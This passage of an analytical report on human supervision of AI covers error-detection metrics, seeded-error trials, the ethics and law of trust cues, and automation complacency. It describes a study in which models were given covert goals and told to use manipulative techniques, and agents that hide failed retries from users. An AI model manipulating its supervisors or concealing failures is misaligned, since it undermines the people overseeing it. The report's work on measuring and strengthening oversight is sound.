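Users can miss more errors because they have become worse at recognising them, or because they now need stronger grounds before they object. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that users override and F the share of right outputs that they override. The standard formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

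d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The sensitivity, d', measures how well users tell wrong outputs from right ones, and it is 0 if they override both equally often. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant users are to object, and it is positive if they lean towards accepting. The formulas assume that the evidence users rely on varies equally for right and wrong outputs.

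Suppose users override 70 of 100 wrong outputs and 20 of 100 right ones, and a new voice lowers these numbers to 50 and 8.

| | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old voice | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| New voice | 50% | 8% | 1.41 | 0.70 |

Users can tell the system's correct outputs from its errors as well as before, but they object less. Teaching them to recognise errors would be a poor remedy, because they haven't lost that skill.

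Whether the change in voice does harm overall depends on how serious a missed error is compared with a needless override. In 1,000 outputs with a 5 percent error rate, users miss 15 errors and make 190 needless overrides with the old voice, compared with 25 missed errors and 76 needless overrides with the new one. The new voice therefore leads to 10 more missed errors and 114 fewer needless overrides, which is worse overall if a missed error is more than about 11 times as harmful as a needless override. The change may be worthwhile for product descriptions in a web shop, but it almost certainly isn't for tumour scans.

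Readers comparing studies need to know what each one counted as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. That coding leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so the old voice's criterion would be −0.16.

If a user catches all five errors in a small sample, the hit rate H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92. The same correction applies to false alarms.

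### The undetected error rate

These measures describe the user. The people affected by a decision care about the share of all outputs that are wrong and get past the user, which depends on the system as well:

U = e × (1 − v × q)

In this formula, e is the system's error rate, v is the share of errors that users check, and q is the chance that a check succeeds. Users catch an error only if they check it and the check succeeds, so they catch a share vq of the errors and miss the rest.

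| | e | v | q | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.6% |
| Friendlier manner, less checking | 5% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.4% |
| Better performance, less checking | 3% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0% |

Checking falls by the same amount in the last two rows, and trust might rise equally in both. But users miss more errors than before with the friendlier system, and fewer with the more accurate one. With v at 0.4, users are better off than at the start only if the error rate falls below about 3.8 percent.

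The variable v is the share of errors that users check, which can differ a lot from the share of outputs they check. A user who checks only one output in five may still check most of the errors if she knows where the system tends to fail. This is the practical value of what Lee and See called specificity, and it means that a drop in total checking is not necessarily a loss.

Measuring v and q separately shows what needs fixing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance, and doubting an answer is different from looking it up. A developer can log whether users opened the source document or ran the code. The log is imperfect because people open documents without reading them and check simple sums in their heads. But the formula requires only the catch rate, vq, which the tester can measure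 even when checks leave no trace.

A check should count as successful only if it results in a correct output. *Beyond AI advice* uses a formula for the joint accuracy of a person and an AI in which rejecting wrong advice helps only when the person's own answer is right. U also leaves out correct outputs that users replace with wrong ones, so it should be reported with the under-reliance rate. It counts all errors equally, which is fine for spelling but not for drug doses, so a hospital would want a separate U for errors that could injure someone.

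### Running a seeded-error test

In ordinary use, nobody has a full list of the system's errors, so nobody can count the ones users missed. A seeded-error test avoids this problem by placing known errors among the outputs.

1. Collect errors that the system has really made, keeping the usual mixture of types and severity. Have an expert confirm that each is wrong and that the outputs around it are right. Mix them into normal work at close to the system's normal error rate.

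2. Assign users at random to the current version or the changed one, and give both groups the same outputs. Only the feature under test should differ. Without the control arm, a fall in catches after a new voice might just reflect a busy month.

3. Make sure no planted error can do harm. The tester can use closed cases, or have software hold back every seeded output that a user accepts.

4. Run repeated sessions over several weeks and record what users accept, override and check. Don't reveal the answers along the way unless the real job does so, because feedback of that kind was what taught the participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues to distinguish a good adviser from a bad one.

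5. Debrief everyone. Users should learn which outputs were planted and have a chance to object to the use of their data. Open questions about why they accepted an error are more informative than asking whether they trusted the system. If the test involves deception, users should know beforehand that some deception may occur, as they did in the study by Jones and colleagues.

The number of seeded errors depends on the size of the change the tester wants to detect. In the friendliness example, the catch rate falls from 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 percent. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall, the number needed in each arm is

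n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p is their average. This gives about 146 seeded errors per arm. At an error rate of 5 percent, users in each arm would have to review about 2,900 outputs to meet that many.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is rarely true because careful users catch more of them than careless users do. If each user sees m errors and the correlation between results from the same user is ρ, the tester should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten errors per user and a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from 146 to about 277 errors per arm, or 28 users who each review 200 outputs.

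A developer who wants to show that a change is harmless should decide in advance how large a drop in errors caught would be unacceptable, and test enough people to detect a drop of that size. Otherwise, the developer could easily get a reassuring result by testing too few people to reveal the harm.

### How a seeded-error test can mislead

Users who expect planted errors will look for them. If both groups check nearly everything, the test will find no difference between two voices, even if the voices would lead to quite different amounts of checking in ordinary use. Knowing they are being tested can also make people more compliant, as it did for those of Salem's participants who obeyed the robot because they were in an experiment. In a driving-simulator study that Law and Scheutz describe, people who believed that a crash would give them a small electric shock took over from the automated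 car more often. A test in which mistakes have no consequences may therefore underestimate how much users check at work.

Planted errors are often too easy to spot. A patient aged 340 will stand out to anyone who checks, whereas a model's real mistakes may read as smoothly as its correct answers. If users check 60 percent of both planted and real errors, and their checks catch every planted error but only half of the real ones, a system with a 5 percent error rate will appear to have a U of 2.0 percent when the true figure is 3.5 percent. Planting errors at a higher rate to save time also distorts the result, because users who keep meeting errors have good reason to become more suspicious.

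A short test can overstate or understate how much users will rely on a system later. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on chatbots started high and fell only as people saw evidence of inaccuracy, so one session with a new system may overstate how much users will accept later. With a system that seldom fails, people may instead check carefully in the first week and hardly at all by the sixth month. Fike and colleagues warn that an experiment with a single error is weak evidence of how reliance changes over repeated use. Salem and colleagues ask what would happen if a home robot worked correctly for two years and then made one serious mistake. Researchers cannot test that in a laboratory session, but a developer can keep planting a few harmless errors after release and track whether users catch fewer of them over time.

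## Deciding whether an adjustment is legitimate

Knowing which features raise trust does not settle which of them a developer may use. Hancock helped write two reviews that differ on how much trust to aim for. *Evolving Trust in Robots* recommends appropriate trust, while *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* leaves the level to the designer. On the slide that warned about malevolent systems, he also asked how anyone could establish objective levels of reliability, which are needed to judge how much trust is appropriate.

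Even with them, "appropriate" describes only how much people trust a system, not why. Suppose clinicians undertrust an accurate scan-reading tool, and its developer falsely tells them that a famous hospital uses it. Their trust may rise to the level its accuracy warrants. But if a later update makes the tool less accurate, their trust could easily stay the same, because it never depended on accuracy.

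### Trust for the right reasons

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović, Tim Miller and Yoav Goldberg call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They define trust and trustworthiness relative to a contract, which is a specific behavior the user expects of the system, such as flagging every fracture. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract. Users can gain warranted trust in the system by seeing that it reasons soundly or by learning that it has done well in tests.

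Because the definition is causal, an experiment could test whether trust is warranted by making the system worse without changing how it looks or sounds, then measuring whether trust falls. Clinicians' trust in the scan reader above might not fall at all, which would show that their trust was unwarranted even when its level was right.

In her 2013 talk *What We Don't Understand About Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that it makes no sense to aim for more trust, since trusting the untrustworthy is a mistake. She argued that people and institutions should aim to be trustworthy, by which she meant competent, honest and reliable, and then give others usable evidence that they are. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. Customers have a reason to trust the shop because it has made itself vulnerable to them. An AI developer could do something similar by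 publishing an error rate and accepting liability if the system exceeds it.

O'Neill's advice suits supervising users, whose job is to judge evidence, but they can rarely check enough outputs to notice small differences in reliability. So the developer has to supply the evidence and decide how to present it. The presentation will affect trust even if the developer isn't trying to change it, so the developer has to know which kinds of influence are manipulative.

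### What counts as manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement, and coercion removes acceptable options. A manipulator leaves the options in place and steers the choice by exploiting a weakness. Manipulation does not require false beliefs. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app might tell them they were $10 away from making $330. This could be true, but the figure was arbitrary and exploited people's preoccupation with goals. An AI developer would do something similar by adding a delay before each answer so that the system seemed to deliberate.

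In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle objects that much manipulation is not hidden. A teenager who nags for a new phone conceals nothing, and the targets of guilt trips often know what is going on. Everyone can hear a warm voice too, but users may not notice that they have begun to check less. Susser and colleagues' definition covers influence that people could not easily become aware of, so it may still fit the voice.

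Other philosophers define manipulation by its effect on reasoning. Hardly any everyday manipulation qualifies if it has to bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Counting every non-rational influence would make it manipulative to dress well for an interview, or for a developer to choose an attractive typeface.

Noggle himself identifies manipulation by whether the influence leads to a mistake. In 1996 he described it as an attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of their proper standards. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation. In 2025 he extended the account to pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. That explanation of pressure is disputed, and *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects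 the earlier version of the account while granting that it handles many standard cases. For supervising users, though, Noggle's account focuses on the right concern, which is the mistake of leaving a wrong output unchecked.

All of this fits a designer who intends to mislead users better than it fits a typical product team. A team may let software try out different layouts, voices and notifications and keep whichever makes users accept the most. The version it keeps may exploit a weakness even though nobody intended to mislead anyone. Michael Klenk, whose account Noggle also discusses, covers this case by defining manipulation as influencing people while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to them. A team that releases the most persuasive voice without finding out why it persuades would be negligent in this sense.

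Philosophers also disagree about how bad manipulation is. Shlomo Cohen argues that it is not typically bad, because people constantly smooth over awkwardness and calm each other's insecurities by non-rational means. A chatbot's friendly greeting seems similar. Patricia Greenspan argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it breaches the terms of a relationship. Her view explains why friendliness that is innocent towards a shopper can be objectionable towards a user who is supervising the chatbot, just as it would be wrong for an accountant to charm an auditor into skipping a page.

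In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues turned some of these ideas into measurements at Google DeepMind. They distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to get around a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India formed a view on a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side, and others talked to a model with a covert goal of promoting one side. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and another not to deceive anyone.

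In the policy discussions, 30.3 percent of responses contained at least one of these techniques when the model had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only the covert goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs, and both generally did better than the cards. In the finance and health studies, instructions to manipulate did make the model more effective on some measures.

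A developer therefore can't judge a design just by counting manipulative phrases in transcripts. A large effect doesn't show that manipulation took place either, because Akbulut and colleagues' measure of success includes honest persuasion. The eight techniques they counted also leave out most of the features that trust researchers study, such as names and voices. The technique closest to those features is making people doubt their own perception, which could well stop a supervising user from objecting to an error.

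### What developers' own rules cover

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should influence people. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, limits Claude to legitimate means of influence: evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Companies that build products on Claude may give it another name and personality, but it should never deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks.

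Anthropic judges dependence by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and in that case relying on the model is fine. The model should not try to increase engagement or reliance for their own sake. Anthropic also wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether that trust is warranted, which is close to what Jacovi and his co-authors proposed.

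OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, bars the assistant from steering users to pursue its own agenda. The ban covers psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts. The assistant should also express uncertainty where it matters and avoid flattery. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section intended to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant.

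These rules mostly govern what a model does in conversation, but a product team usually chooses the logo, the voice, the position of the accept button and the number of clicks it takes to open a source. A model can follow every rule even if its interface discourages checking. Neither company's document limits how many errors a supervising user may miss.

### Three tests

A cue is any feature that users may take as a sign of how far to trust a system, such as a badge, a voice or a confidence score. The accounts above suggest three tests for a cue, though not as a set. This report combines them, and a developer could reasonably give them different weights.

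1. Truth: is what the cue leads people to believe about the system true?
2. Disclosure: would the cue still work if users knew why the developer chose it?
3. Errors: does the undetected error rate stay level or fall?

The truth test applies to the impression users form, so a cue that is literally true can still fail it. "Tested on two million scans" may be correct but suggest that the system is more accurate than the tests showed. After showing users the cue, a developer can ask them what they think the system can do and compare their answers with its measured performance.

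To run the disclosure test, a developer could tell half the users the purpose of the cue, for example "We chose this voice because people accept more recommendations from it." If the effect disappears, the cue depended on concealment. If the effect survives, the result is ambiguous, because users may think the cue gives them a good reason or may be unable to resist it, as with a guilt trip they recognize. So the developer should also ask the informed users whether they object.

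The error test requires a trial with planted errors, and it matters mainly where other people depend on the user's checking. It can reveal a problem with a cue that seems harmless when judged on truth and disclosure. For example, a pleasant voice may imply nothing false about the system, and users may like it just as much when they know why the developer chose it, but they may still check the system less.

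Some cases are easy to decide. Suppose a diagnostic tool carries an "Approved by doctors" badge, but the doctors approved only an earlier version, and a trial shows that clinicians miss more errors when they see the badge. The badge gives a false impression, and clinicians who knew this would discount it. It fails all three tests, so the developer should remove it.

It is harder to decide when a lie makes people more careful. Suppose a scan reader gets 5 percent of its outputs wrong. Staff check 60 percent of the errors and recognise 80 percent of those they check, so undetected errors make up 2.6 percent of all outputs. The developer is worried about complacency and tells staff that the error rate is 10 percent. They now check 80 percent of the errors, and the undetected error rate falls:

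5% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 1.8%

The cue passes the error test because 8 fewer errors get through per 1,000 scans. But it is false, and it would probably stop working once staff learned the truth.

The lie can be defended because it protects patients, and few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. Noggle's example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But if manipulation always counts against an action to some extent, even the interrogator should use an honest method when one is available. The hospital could use honest methods, such as announcing that it plants errors among the scans or showing staff which kinds of scan the tool most often gets wrong.

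The lie also causes harms that a short trial would miss. Staff would spend time rechecking correct readings, and if they discovered the lie, they might ignore the developer's next warning even if it was true. The developer should reject the lie, and in ordinary cases the truth test should come before the error test. The answer would be less obvious if every honest method had failed and patients were dying.

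### Objections to the tests

A system that talks must have some voice, and any voice may affect how carefully people check, but that doesn't justify choosing one because it makes people less careful. Designers sometimes defend a persuasive cue by pointing out that no design is neutral. Noggle replies to this kind of argument with a story about a crowded subway car. Jones, on his way to a job interview, can't avoid bumping into people, and he takes the opportunity to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. If several voices are equally easy to understand, the one with the lowest undetected error rate is the natural choice.

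The objection that undertrust also costs lives is stronger, because the error test ignores needless overrides. Suppose that in 1,000 scans, staff let 26 errors through and also replace 100 correct readings with wrong ones. The developer then shows them the tool's measured record:

| | Errors that get through | Correct readings replaced | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 26 | 100 | 126 |
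| After | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The undetected error rate has risen from 2.6 to 3.0 percent, so the display fails the error test. But if staff correct every error they catch, and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, patients are much better off.

The error test should therefore be a default that a developer can depart from with evidence, including counts of both kinds of mistake and an estimate of the harm each does. The hospital should make that estimate, because the vendor profits when staff accept more outputs. A risk of undertrust does not justify a misleading cue, however. In this example, trust rises because staff have learned something true about the tool.

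Users may also want a pleasant persona for themselves. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that autonomous people would not rationally reject all manipulation, since much of it is benign and romance may even require it. If an adult knowingly picks a flattering companion for evening conversation, her choice largely justifies the flattery. A clinician's choice is a weaker justification, because the patients who bear the risk of missed errors didn't make it. The hospital could still offer clinicians several personas, provided each has passed the error test.

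### What European law would catch

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some practices and sets design rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring or built into medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules that matter most to supervising users.

| Provision | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
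| Article 50(1) | telling people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Articles 13 and 14 | instructions and human oversight | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Article 5(1)(a) bans marketing or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they meet certain conditions. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can be to someone other than the person deceived, so the ban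 might cover a false claim of accuracy that led clinicians to miss patients' tumours.

A soothing voice that makes clinicians slightly less careful would probably not fall under the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation. It may not count as a manipulative technique, and it would be hard to show that the voice, rather than tiredness, caused a clinician to miss something. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the Act defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes, so it doesn't cover attempts that fail or do only minor harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 place lawful persuasion outside the ban. They also recognise that systems can learn manipulative techniques nobody intended, for example from training on human approval.

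Article 13 will require providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that include the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. A provider who omitted poor results on children's scans would violate this requirement. The requirement would not cover a clinician's general impression that the tool is dependable if that impression came from the tool's voice or appearance.

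Article 14 comes closest to addressing the supervising user's problem. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. A provider who ignored the problem entirely would break this rule. But overseers can know about automation bias and still miss errors, and the Article sets no minimum for how many they must catch. A provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough, but a trial with planted errors would be much better evidence that people can oversee the system.

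The scope of these duties is narrower than it looks:

- Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval law, so Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to driver assistance.
- The 2026 amendment gave machinery similar treatment, which affects many industrial robots. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Whether a new voice would count as a significant change is unclear.
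- Employers must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI, with an exception, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, for cases where this is obvious. Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), lists chatbots, AI agents, voice assistants and avatars among the systems covered. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the Article. The Commission approved their content on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready. The guidelines are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* says they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

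A company that passed off its chatbot as a human employee would violate Article 50(1). The article offers little protection to users who supervise an AI, because they nearly always know already that it is an AI and need to know instead when it is wrong.

### What American law would catch

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bars unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company did not intend to mislead them. This standard is close to the truth test because it covers the overall impression as well as the literal claim.

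The rule works best against false numbers. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found it was 53 percent accurate on general text. A 2024 case under Texas consumer law involved users who supervise a system's output. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a tool that summarised patients' records for clinicians, and claimed that its rate of severe hallucinations (serious invented statements) was below 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general considered the figure probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it defined and calculated any such figures it used in its marketing.

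Deception law can also apply to a product's name, as rulings on driver-assistance systems show, but a warm voice contains no specific claim that a regulator could prove false. The FTC's power over unfair practices might go further. It covers practices that cause substantial injury which consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the harm. In a 2023 post, *The Luring Test*, the FTC attorney Michael Atleson warned companies about exploiting "unearned human trust" in generative AI. His post was not a rule. A case against a warm voice would still need evidence of substantial injury, and few companies run the kind of trial that could provide it.

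State chatbot laws mostly concern whether people know they are talking to a machine. Since 2019, California has barred companies from using bots that pose as human to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to remind users regularly that the companion isn't human. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires a notice where a reasonable person might mistake a companion chatbot for a human. It also requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. SB 243 excludes bots that companies use only for customer service or internal operations, so it would not normally cover a hospital's scan reader.

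Another California law, AB 489, comes closer to regulating a trust cue. Since January 2026, it has barred developers from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that an AI system's advice comes from a licensed health professional. A chatbot that introduced itself to patients as "Dr Ellis" could break this law, but one called "Ellis" probably would not, even if patients trusted it just as much.

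## Improving reliability, and the fall in checking that can follow

Making a system fail less often has the strongest claim to legitimacy of any way to raise trust, because the developer can truthfully tell users what changed and why. It can still fail the error test, because people who encounter fewer errors tend to check less and then miss more of the errors that remain.

### Which errors people respond to

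Users respond to the errors they see, which may be a poor sample of the errors a system makes. A detector might find 48 of every 50 tumours and wrongly flag 5 percent of healthy scans. If 50 scans in 10,000 show a tumour, the detector raises about 546 alarms, and 498 of them are false. A clinician who follows up every alarm finds nothing about ten times out of eleven. Frequent false alarms are a common reason people stop using an automated aid, and designers often cause them by forgetting how rare the real event is.

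The two missed tumours affect her trust much less, because no alert prompts her to look and she may not learn of the misses for months. A developer could therefore raise trust by making the detector less sensitive. Suppose false alarms drop to 100 and missed tumours rise to 10. Total errors fall from 500 to 110, so a single error rate would improve, and clinicians will probably prefer the new version, but it misses five times as many tumours.

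Errors on easy tasks stand out because users can see at once that the answer is wrong. Users may also infer that a system that can't count coffee mugs can't do tax law, an inference that works fairly well for people but not for current AI models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the Google researchers required a model to be right every time across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8 percent.

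Random slips alone would produce much of that gap, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time gets four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The questions are also harder for models than typical easy questions, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model in a trial panel got wrong. Each of the five best models could get every family right at least some of the time. This matters for supervision because a user who sees one correct answer learns that the model can do the task, but not that it will get it right the next time.

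The timing of errors also matters. Fike and colleagues report that in an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, trust declined slowly and only partly after the AI made mistakes. People may therefore go on trusting a system that worked well at first, despite evidence that it has become less reliable.

### Automation complacency

Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for the decline in checking. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it makes people miss failures. Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched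 between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either routine.

The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it doesn't quite show that people check less because a system is good. They may check less because it is predictable. This is awkward for developers, since consistency is what Kelly and colleagues want from a model.

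In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research that followed and found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

Even without automation, people searching images miss a larger share of targets when 2 percent of the images contain one than when 50 percent do. When targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people answer "absent" sooner, look at fewer objects and become more reluctant to report a target. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. A radiologist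 checking a scan that an AI has already marked as clear has a further reason to stop searching early.

### Programmers supervising agents

The best field data on how supervision changes with experience comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asked users to approve each action at the time of the study. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time, and that this rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers.

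Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to monitoring the agent and stepping in. That may be right, but the data can't show that this monitoring works. Only 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A newcomer who rejects a command at the prompt has no need to interrupt, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months of signing up was probably an unusual user from the start.

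Between August and December, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Without knowing which errors staff missed, nobody can tell how much of that fall came from less checking.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through, researchers changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

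Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in human review looking weak. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and those who reached 50 prompts may just have been the ones who clicked fastest. But the figures fit the behavior of ordinary users, who approve 97 percent of permission prompts and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. The same users reject 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans. They often do so because of taste rather than because they found an error, but they evidently still read the plans.

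### When better performance is still a net gain

Better performance reduces the undetected error rate if the drop in errors outweighs the drop in checking. With e (error rate), v (share of errors checked) and q (chance that a check succeeds) as before, the condition is

new e < old e × (1 − old v × q) / (1 − new v × q)

This gives the limit in the earlier example, where v fell from 0.6 to 0.4:

5% × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.4 × 0.8) = 5% × 0.52 / 0.68 ≈ 3.8%

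If every check succeeded, the limit would be 3.3 percent. If the error rate fell below 2.6 percent, users would be better off than before even if they stopped checking.

How much improvement is enough depends heavily on how good the checking was to begin with.

| Share of errors caught before | Share caught after | Error rate must fall from 5% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 5% | 4.4% |
| 48% | 32% | 3.8% |
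| 95% | 80% | 1.25% |

The top row uses the catch rates from Anthropic's testers early and late in a session. When people catch so few errors, their checking can't get much worse, so almost any real improvement in reliability offsets the decline. But if a team starts out catching 95 percent of errors, its system must become four times as reliable to offset a decline in checking that might not alarm anyone.

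The calculation holds q constant, which is optimistic. Developers tend to fix the errors that users notice and report, so the remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot. If q also fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the limit in the middle row would drop from 3.8 to about 3.3 percent.

An average can also improve while the worst errors get through more often. Suppose an update to a drug-dosing assistant fixes many wording mistakes but none of its dangerous doses, and staff become less careful:

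| Per 10,000 outputs | Before: made | Before: missed | After: made | After: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 490 | 258 | 290 | 198 |
| Dangerous doses | 10 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| All errors | 500 | 260 | 300 | 204 |

The undetected error rate falls from 2.60 to 2.04 percent, but three times as many dangerous doses reach patients. The update does more harm than good if one dangerous dose is worse than 15 minor errors, as it surely is.

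Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own averages. Only 0.8 percent of the agent actions it sampled from its customers' systems appeared irreversible, but in a sample of nearly a million that is about 8,000 actions. Many would have been as harmless as an email to a customer, but the percentage doesn't show how many were worse.

Developers should still fix errors in a product, even if people then check it less. If they find that an update increases the number of serious errors that go undetected, they should fix those errors too or find a way to keep people checking.

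### Real improvements and managed impressions

A developer can also make a system seem more reliable without improving it, by controlling which outputs users see. For example, a demonstration can show only the best of several attempts. Kelly and colleagues' data shows how much this can inflate apparent reliability, since all five leading models scored 100 percent when one correct answer in four was enough. A company that chooses its benchmarks after seeing the results gets much the same effect.

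Easy first tasks can lead an individual user to trust a system too much. Suppose a product opens with 20 sample tasks that the system gets right 99 percent of the time, but it is right only 90 percent of the time on the user's real work. She has an 82 percent chance of seeing no errors in the sample tasks, compared with 12 percent if she had started with 20 of her own. If her trust declines as slowly as trust did in Klingbeil's experiment, she may check too little for weeks. Sample tasks are a reasonable way to teach the controls, and the developer can remove most of the harm by including a few that the system often gets wrong.

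Hidden failures are harder to judge. An agent that retries after failing and shows only the successful attempt looks more reliable than it is if the user takes its record as evidence of how it performs without retries. But if it retries in the same way on all her work and tests each result properly, her outputs really are more reliable. The record she sees should come from the conditions she will rely on, so a demonstration with retries is misleading if the product she buys runs only once.

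### Keeping people checking

People relax when a system's reliability is steady. Planted errors can have an effect similar to varying the reliability, without making the system less accurate as real errors would. Airports already use planted errors in threat image projection, in which software inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of passengers' bags, usually in 1 to 4 percent of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. If it did, she inspects the bag again without the inserted image.

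Laboratory evidence supports the principle well. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters among similar ones and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment this raised the detection of rare targets from 68.7 to 74.4 percent, with hardly any false alarms. The gain is modest, but other remedies have done worse. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help, and neither did splitting the image in two. A forced delay before answering did not remove the problem. Filming people improved their searching overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets.

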